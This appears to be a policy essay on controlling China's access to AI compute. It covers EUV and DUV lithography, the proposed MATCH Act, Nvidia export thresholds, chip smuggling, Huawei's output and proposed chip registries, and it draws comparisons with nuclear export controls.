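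EUV machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on dual-use goods, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to sell one outside the European Union. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the sale of a machine that a Chinese customer had ordered at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China has not been able to buy one since.

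### The suspicion of June 2026

In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told senior ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) summarises the dispute, which Bloomberg first reported. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. Unnamed US officials said they had indications that ASML was exporting EUV-related equipment and not acting in good faith. They declined to give evidence, saying it was sensitive, and none has become public since.

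ASML's defence was essentially that the machines are easy to inspect, and that nobody could move one, let alone run it, without the company's knowledge. An EUV machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds only a few dozen a year. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, adds that the machines travel in large cargo planes and need extensive installation and calibration. Liu also reports that some in the industry ridiculed the American suspicion.

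ASML's argument is persuasive for complete, working machines. Only a few hundred exist, all at known factories, so a missing one would be conspicuous, unlike a hidden centrifuge plant. The argument is much weaker for parts. A mirror or a laser module fits in a crate and may have passed through several owners since leaving ASML. If anything from an EUV machine has reached China, it is more likely to be parts than a whole machine.

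### How long China would need

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government aimed to make chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. According to Gilli and colleagues, former ASML engineers reportedly helped to build the prototype by studying components and reverse-engineering older machines.

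In a second announcement, in October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype EUV light source. The company said that 90% of the components were Chinese and that it would commercialise the source within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the prototype's performance falls far short of what commercial production requires, and that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade.

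Some of this doubt comes from earlier announcements. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China had drawn attention a few years before with a claimed DUV machine, and that Ahn had not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Ahn also compared Langdao Silex with Esol, a Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment. Esol could truthfully announce that it had built a source and printed a pattern with it, but that would mean little for chip production. A light source is only one part of the machine, and a weak source makes the machine slow even if everything else works.

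Ahn thought China might be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure within China, where state-funded projects have to show results and publicity attracts more money. Either motive is a reason to give the dates less weight, though it doesn't make the claims false.

ASML's history supports the longer estimates. It delivered its first EUV development machines to research centres in 2006, and chips made with EUV went on sale only in 2019. China has the advantage of knowing that the method works and roughly how it works. But ASML could buy the best mirrors and lasers available, while a Chinese builder has to develop its own.

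The two sets of dates also refer to different achievements. The 2028 or 2030 target is for making working chips with a prototype, while the Korean experts' dates are for a machine that a factory would want to use. Crude technology was enough for enrichment, because a few thousand primitive centrifuges can enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Whether a crude EUV machine would be enough depends on how many chips a state needs.

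A rough calculation suggests that a state that ignored cost could get some use from even a very slow EUV machine, well before it had a commercial product. Suppose an ASML machine prints 160 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time, and that each wafer needs 20 EUV layers and holds 60 large AI chips. It could then print nearly 3 million chips a year. A machine running at 1% of that speed would print about 29,000. If a third of them worked, that would be roughly 10,000 chips, enough for the example training run described at the start. Leading developers now use far more chips than that, so China would need many such machines to compete, and even the slowest would have to align its layers as precisely as ASML's machines do.

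### Whether having a machine is enough to copy it

Gilli and colleagues argue that even if China obtained an EUV machine, it would learn less from it than US officials fear. Engineers who took one apart could learn how individual components work and see some of the designers' choices. They would still lack ASML's experience of making thousands of interdependent processes work together, its long record of failed attempts, its relationships with suppliers and the ability to maintain the machine. Much of this is tacit knowledge, the lack of which also held back centrifuge programmes.

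Drawings and parts would probably not be enough to copy an EUV machine. Libya had both and still failed to build the better type of centrifuge, which is far simpler. Pakistan did succeed with stolen designs, but it also had Khan's experience from Urenco's programme. If the reports about Shenzhen are right, China has recruited people with similar experience. Gore-Langton mentions a 2018 US ruling that a competitor founded by former ASML employees had stolen the company's secrets. For an exporter, former engineers are probably a bigger risk than a smuggled machine, and a licence requirement for hardware would not stop them.

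On this evidence, EUV passes the lead-time test. China has been cut off from EUV machines since 2019, and it probably needs at least four more years to make any chips with its own machine and perhaps more than ten to make them in quantity. But withholding EUV has not kept China from making AI chips, because it had a substitute.

### Immersion DUV and multi-patterning

Immersion DUV machines shine 193-nanometre laser light through a lens and a thin layer of water onto the wafer. The water lets the lens focus light arriving at steeper angles, which sharpens the image. The usual formula for the narrowest line a machine can print in a dense pattern is

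line width = k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles the lens or mirrors can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion machine has an NA of 1.35, so its limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but its wavelength is so short that its limit is about 10 nanometres.

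The finest wires in a "7-nanometre" class chip (the name is a marketing label, not a measurement) are about 20 nanometres wide, with gaps of the same width. An immersion machine cannot print this pattern in one exposure, so factories use multi-patterning, which builds up one dense layer from several coarser steps.

To make lines closer together than one exposure can print, a factory can split the pattern between two masks, each with its lines twice as far apart. It prints and etches the first set, recoats the wafer, and prints the second set in the gaps. If the second exposure lands a few nanometres off, some wires end up too close together. Another method needs only one exposure for the lines. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches away everything except the film on their sides. Each original line leaves two thin ones, and a second round leaves four.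 This produces only regular stripes, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

Every extra step takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Engineers often estimate yield, the share of chips that work, as

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The losses grow quickly with the size of the chip. Take a phone processor of 1 square centimetre and an AI chip of 6, with 0.2 defects per square centimetre. About 82% of the phone chips work and 30% of the AI chips. If multi-patterning doubles the defects, the phone chip's yield falls to 67% and the AI chip's to 9%. (These are illustrative figures, and designers soften the loss by switching off faulty sections and selling the rest of the chip.)

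China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, nevertheless makes 7-nanometre chips this way. Gilli and colleagues call the method economically inefficient and hard to scale, and expect it to become less and less competitive at 5 nanometres and below. At 5 nanometres the finest wires are about 14 nanometres wide, so splitting the pattern in two is no longer enough. But a government that wants its own AI chips can subsidise the method despite its inefficiency. IO+ reports that it is costlier and has lower yields but still lets Huawei produce its Ascend AI chips.

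According to IO+, Chinese factories bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and China now has more than 300 running. @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, estimates that China has 350 immersion machines. The author is pseudonymous but claims 30 years' experience in semiconductor lithography.

The Netherlands did not tighten controls on ASML's more advanced DUV machines until September 2023, after an agreement with the United States and Japan. Later that year it partly revoked a licence covering two models bound for China, but it has continued to license other immersion machines. According to Asia Times, factories use one model, the NXT:1980Fi, among others, to make chips from 16 down to 7 nanometres.

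Immersion DUV still does fairly well on two of the tests. Only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make machines good enough for advanced chips, so the Netherlands and Japan could agree to withhold them. Lead time is also longer than China's general progress in chipmaking would suggest. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that domestic production meets about 1% of China's lithography needs. Some forecasters expect China to make its own immersion machines by 2030, but @lithos_graphein disagrees because China has been failing at it for nearly two decades. Even Nikon, whose machines @lithos_graphein considers as good as ASML's, cannot get them into advanced factories.

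Suppliers can withhold new machines, but the 300 or more already in China will keep working for as long as someone can maintain them.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress proposed a bill covering both new and installed machines. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would have the government refuse licences to sell any immersion DUV machine to China or to service such machines there. It defines servicing to include calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. Foreign-owned factories already in China, such as Samsung's, would be exempt from the countrywide ban.

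For other equipment, the Senate bill would write the few-holders test into law. It covers equipment that no "country of concern", such as China, makes in sufficient volume and at comparable quality. Sufficient volume means enough to meet 75% of demand from all such countries. Comparable quality means that advanced chipmakers outside those countries would be as willing to buy the product as they would be to buy the market leader's.

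The United States makes no immersion machines, so the bill depends on its allies. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies, citing the American technology in the machines. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a company that defied these rules could face fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. The bill would also bind the administration, which has not substantially updated its chip controls since December 2024.

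The House of Representatives has softened its version. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, wrote in April that the revised bill was weaker overall but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines. The changes are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

| | U.S. Senate bill as introduced | U.S. House of Representatives substitute |
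|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing at listed Chinese factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required, with no stated policy of refusal |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

ChinaTalk calls the two versions identical in substance, but they differ on servicing, which it considers the most important part of the bill. Under the House text, an administration could presumably keep granting service licences. But under one clause officials would certify each year that they review service applications "under the same standard", which may mean the presumption of denial that applies to sales.

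The MATCH Act is not yet law, though the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Supporters have since tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress wants to pass before the end of the year. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip measures in that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, has said that the MATCH Act is too broad and may have to wait until next year for amendments, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December.

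The Dutch government wants Congress to drop the bill. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the United States should not decide export policy for Dutch companies. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the Netherlands is working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and would ask the US government not to apply the restrictions if they became law. Sjoerdsma planned to argue against the bill in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

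Money is part of the reason. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. In decrees adopted this year, China has also threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could violate Chinese law by following American law.

CSIS also objects that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot legally control goods that are not on the Wassenaar list. This seems overstated, since the Netherlands used a national measure for its DUV restrictions in 2023. CSIS makes a stronger practical point that new controls would require slow legislative work in both countries, and 150 days is very little time for it.

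### Whether a servicing ban would stop the machines

Lithography machines need almost continuous maintenance, so ASML keeps engineers at its customers' factories full time to calibrate them, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. American toolmakers are already barred from doing such work at advanced Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies can still do it. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the foreign-made tools in China's advanced factories would be inoperable within a year if this servicing were cut off.

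ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese, and many are subcontractors. If ASML left, they would stay, and Chinese factories would hire them at higher salaries. Parts are a harder problem. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and it is unclear whether the bill would stop the main suppliers, Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton, from delivering replacements. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply them instead, and the trade in unauthorised parts is already large. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* concludes that nobody really knows what would happen, but that if the lithography machines did fail, China would have nothing to replace them with, and its advanced chipmaking might stop for some years.

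Opponents of the ban think it could help China build its own machines. @lithos_graphein argues that once ASML left, the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna could service and take apart a fleet worth more than $25 billion. It would also gain access to the machines' data, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the factories running the machines cannot currently see. @lithos_graphein would let ASML keep selling some immersion machines to China, because no factory will buy an untested domestic machine while it can get ASML's. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has also said the act would speed up Chinese development of competing technology. Dassen has an interest in saying so, and Zhang writes for a Chinese state newspaper, but the argument doesn't depend on either of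 them.

It conflicts with the view of Gilli and colleagues that access to a machine is not enough to reproduce it. Chinese factories already have hundreds of immersion machines, and China still makes almost none of its own. But a factory now has little reason to dismantle a machine that earns money and that ASML will repair. Under a servicing ban, ASML would no longer repair the machines, and the factories would have to learn how they work to keep them running. They would learn a good deal about maintenance and spare parts, but perhaps much less about how to build a new machine.

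Servicing is the closest thing in lithography to the black-box terms on which Urenco supplies centrifuges, because the supplier keeps the knowledge and can stop helping. A government can threaten to end that help many times, but once it does, the customer starts to manage without it. Cutting off service would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips for a year or two and make its factories more independent afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the next two years matter. Someone who expects decisive advances in AI very soon would favor a cutoff, while @lithos_graphein, who thinks time is on Washington's side, would oppose it.

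### Phone chips and AI chips from the same machine

Both kinds of lithography machine fail the clear-line test. A lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so a factory can switch from phone processors to AI chips of the same generation on the same machines by changing the masks. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) lists phones, electric vehicles and AI among the uses of chips made with ASML's DUV machines. In 2023, SMIC used its 7-nanometre process for the processor in a Huawei phone, and Huawei's Ascend AI chips come from the same family of processes.

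For enrichment, governments could at least agree on the 20% cap. US export rules set a similar threshold for chips by defining "advanced-node" chips by the structure and size of their features, and suppliers may refuse machines to factories that make them. This threshold separates newer chips from older ones, but doesn't distinguish AI chips from phone chips. It is also hard to enforce, because a factory can buy an immersion machine for older chips and later use it to make newer ones through multi-patterning.

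Withholding lithography machines also affects goods that nobody considers dangerous. China's two main memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's equipment. CSIS warns that cutting off the two companies would raise costs for American data centres and worsen a worldwide shortage in which memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

The Senate bill draws the line by country and ownership, because the machine and its ordinary work don't provide a clear one. ASML could keep servicing its immersion machines in the Chinese city of Wuxi for SK Hynix, a Korean company that makes memory chips there. It would have to stop servicing the same model at the Wuxi factory of Hua Hong, a Chinese company, even if the machine printed only chips for cars.

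## Leading-edge AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has revised the rules several times, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just outside them. This year it approved the sale to China of almost 900,000 chips of a kind it used to refuse. Chips are easy to count, hard to make and hard to hide when used in very large numbers, but no one can tell from a chip what its owner is computing.

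### The comparison with uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. A large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws megawatts of electricity. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Anyone who downloads an algorithm, by contrast, can copy it for free. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In early 2024 Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, and TSMC made most of the world's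 advanced AI chips. By comparison, each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Nvidia now has more competition. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI chips*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI. Those chips had the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip usually used as the unit for comparing AI chips. But Broadcom and Google are American companies that also depend on TSMC, so leading-edge chips still pass the few-holders test. The United States can license or refuse the export of nearly all of them, as long as Taiwan cooperates.

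In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium, since both are slow and expensive and outsiders can monitor them. They concede that the match is inexact. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to uranium, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. For a supplier, selling chips is closer to selling sealed centrifuges than to selling fuel, because a reactor operator has to keep buying fuel, while a chip will run any task its owner likes until it wears out or becomes obsolete.

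The appendix gives other limits. A capable model has many uses, unlike enriched uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so detectors at ports cannot pick them out, and inspectors have no equivalent of the measurements they use to check nuclear declarations. Nuclear controls also took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises.

The most damaging limit is that someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training, which is the hard part of building AI. Knowing how a bomb works, by contrast, has seldom been enough to build one, because the material is hard to obtain.

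### Hiding 32,000 chips

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that past US rules have used as a threshold. A chip like the H100 sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it completes about 3.1 × 10²¹. The run therefore needs

10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight that each weigh about 130 kg and draw 10.2 kilowatts. The run would take 4,000 servers, weighing over 500 tonnes and drawing about 41 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $1 billion. By contrast, a significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium weighs 27.8 kg and takes up about 1.5 litres. A modern centrifuge plant would need only about 30 kilowatts to make that much in a year, so a state hiding the cluster would have to explain over a thousand times as much power consumption.

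A builder could put an AI supercomputer underground, or inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they knew of no underground AI supercomputer. The builder would still need power lines, transformers and cooling equipment, and satellites can see much of this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and supplies its computing equipment with 170 megawatts. The estimate is based partly on satellite images and a model of the site's cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one way to check compliance with future AI agreements.

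A state willing to wait longer would have less to hide. With 8,000 chips, the same run would take a year and draw about 10 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. The state could also spread the chips over several sites, though this would slow the run somewhat.

A state with large declared data centres might not need to hide any chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at roughly 1.2 million H100s, about 14 times that of Huawei's site. If its operator could use all of that capacity for one run, 10²⁶ operations would take two and a half days. By comparison, turning diverted nuclear material into finished weapon parts takes between a week and a year. Counting the chips at a site like Colossus 2 would therefore give almost no warning of such a run.

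Unlike the uranium figure, the compute figure also goes out of date. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, and better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that controls aimed at particular abilities have to keep expanding.

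Aarne and Petrie (2025) are less worried in *Part III* of a study of chip-based guarantees. They point out that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the leaders stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence. Governments could then oversee the most advanced training and let older abilities spread. This is a good answer to the danger of a rival overtaking the leaders, but a poor one to the danger of a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, that gets cheaper every year and is hard to defend against.

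### How the rules define a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most US export controls, defines controlled chips by their performance. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Chips generally do half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so TPP is about the same whichever length the manufacturer advertises.

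The October 2022 rules covered a chip if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. They included the second condition because thousands of chips training one model have to keep sharing their results. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as its A100 and H100 but had slower links, so it could legally export them to China.

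In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links and added a measure of performance density, TPP divided by chip area, to stop sellers from avoiding the rules by offering several small, powerful chips in place of a large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under a 2,400 threshold in the new rules.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Treatment for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
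| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Controlled; case-by-case review from January 2026 |

The H20 did arithmetic at less than a sixth of the H100's speed, but its memory was faster. A model generates text one fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each fragment. Memory speed therefore often limits how fast a model runs, so the H20 was good for running models despite being poor for training them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States required licences for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). These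 sales suggest that plenty of legal circumvention continued after the 2023 rules, although Aarne and Petrie credit those rules with covering the relevant chips and so replacing legal circumvention with smuggling.

Any numerical limit, including the 20% enrichment cap, encourages people to stop just short of it. Enriched uranium has only one number to regulate, its enrichment level, but chip designers can trade one kind of speed for another, so BIS has had to keep finding new things to measure.

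### From refusal to approval

The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, and AMD the similar MI325X, in return for a 25% cut for the US government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS evidently set the limits to include products it had already decided to allow.

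An applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips because of the sale;
- its total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment to confirm the chip's performance;
- the buyer will screen customers who use the chips remotely, and will keep unauthorised ones out.

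The applicant must also name remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. As with the nuclear suppliers' criteria, meeting the conditions does not entitle anyone to a licence. But several of the chip conditions are about protecting American supply, whereas the nuclear criteria are mostly about what the recipient will do with the plant. Existing bans on military use still apply, but the conditions don't otherwise restrict which models an approved Chinese company may train.

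Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." On this view, foreign developers who build on American chips will stay with American products. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues, however, that AI chips, unlike Huawei's 5G telephone equipment, do not tie the buyer to the seller's software. Chinese developers had trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware, and those models compete with American ones. On this evidence, selling American chips to China keeps it buying them but does not lead it to use American AI.

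According to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee later published, BIS had by 11 May approved 879,868 H200s and equivalent chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the approved chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to provide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

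Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had drafted a much wider rule requiring US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official said any discussions of the rule had been preliminary. It would have brought chip controls closer to nuclear practice, in which a supplier licenses sensitive exports to allies as well as adversaries. It would also have covered countries such as Malaysia, through which smugglers have routed chips.

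Few of the approved chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, perhaps 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. It wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology.

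On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. The company's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The US had not imposed a new ban on selling the chips. On 20 November, after a US move that week against China's remote use of newer chips, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that the proper restrictions were in place.

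For much of 2026, the United States was willing to sell leading-edge AI chips to China, but China was reluctant to buy them. Its caution is understandable, since the United States had twice restricted sales and then relaxed the restrictions. That caution also gives Huawei a protected market, which American controls had already done much to create.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. It would be enough for twenty clusters the size of the example above, though the chips went to many different buyers.

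Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which cover chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s that reportedly left legitimate supply chains. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Epoch AI then lowers the total for false allegations and failed deliveries and raises it for undetected smuggling, which gives a middle estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, which gives a middle estimate of 700,000.

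This agreement is less reassuring because the two methods share some of the same cases. The first also depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, with a range from 10% to 80%. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling probably explains some of this gap of over $3 billion, though the gap does not prove it.

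Smugglers have fooled inspectors without much difficulty. CNAS describes one who set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 chips through a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre for the inspectors to see. The chips then went to China. This is much like a state borrowing uranium from another site for the day of an inspection. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose one.

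Smuggling on this scale goes well beyond the occasional leak that nuclear suppliers tolerate, but it has not made the controls pointless. Smuggled chips can cost Chinese buyers up to twice the original price and arrive in unpredictable quantities. Epoch AI estimates that China has received only about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including the chips it makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States.

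### What China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider because Huawei's strongest chip, the Ascend 950, is only about half as fast as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

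Memory is currently a tighter constraint than lithography. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed right beside the processor. The United States restricts its export to China, and Chinese companies are only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how it has coped:

| Huawei chips in 2026 | Memory |
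|---|---|
| 750,000 | A slower type that China can make in volume |
| 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory should become more plentiful later in the decade, and the weakness of Huawei's chips would then matter more. Huawei partly makes up for that weakness by tightly linking 384 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably lose more of their theoretical speed in use. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

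On this forecast, chips pass the lead-time test if the aim is to keep China from matching the United States, but not if it is to keep China from training any model of a given size. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, is already two and a half times as large as the 32,000-chip cluster. The Chinese company Meituan has claimed to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. Even if the claim is exaggerated, China has enough chips of its own for some large training runs. Withholding foreign chips mainly limits the number and size of its training runs and how many people can use the resulting models.

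Most other states have no equivalent of Huawei or SMIC and would take far longer to make an advanced AI chip. Withholding chips from them could work better than withholding centrifuges, which dozens of countries could probably build.

### Registries, location checks and limits built into chips

In 2024 CNAS wrote that neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way of knowing who held a chip after it left the country. Researchers have proposed several remedies, but most do not exist yet.

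Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry that would record who owns each AI chip and, ideally, where it is. It would begin with a census based on chipmakers' sales records. Inspectors would then visit data centres at random to check that the listed chips were there and that there were no unlisted clusters. The census could cover most chips fairly easily, because a few companies own them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards, and they admit that no census could prove that a government has no secret data centre.

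Random checks are good at detecting when many chips are missing. Suppose a site lists 32,000 chips and the owner has secretly removed a tenth of them. An inspector who looks for 50 chips chosen at random has a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or over 99%, of finding at least one missing. If the owner has removed only 32 chips, the chance is about 5%. That low chance of detection may be acceptable, since 32 chips are too few to train a leading model, though they could be enough to run a stolen one.

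A location check could show whether a chip had left the country where its owner registered it. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, and China's coast is about twice as far. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. To make it seem closer, someone would have to extract its secret key and put it in a device near the server. The method is less useful in Hanoi, which is under 200 km from the Chinese border. CNAS thought in 2024 that governments could introduce country-level checks immediately. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that can report where chips are, but it is optional and a smuggler would not install it.

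Other proposals would limit what a chip can do after its sale. Under offline licensing, the chip counts its operations and slows down or stops when it reaches the number its licence allows. A cap on communication between chips would let small groups exchange data quickly but not large ones, so a buyer could run models but not easily train a leading one. Such a cap resembles designing an enrichment plant so that it cannot enrich uranium above 20%.

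Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates how close 20 such mechanisms are to working. Ansari's ratings for monitoring, together with the proposals already described, give this picture:

| Method | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Chip-hours used by each customer | In use, but only within each company |
| Power monitoring | Signs of a large cluster, but not its purpose | Usable now for rough detection |
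| Satellite images | Approximate size of a data centre | In use by researchers |
| Location checks | Greatest possible distance from a server | Technically ready; Nvidia's version is optional |
| International chip registry | Owner and location of each chip | Proposal |
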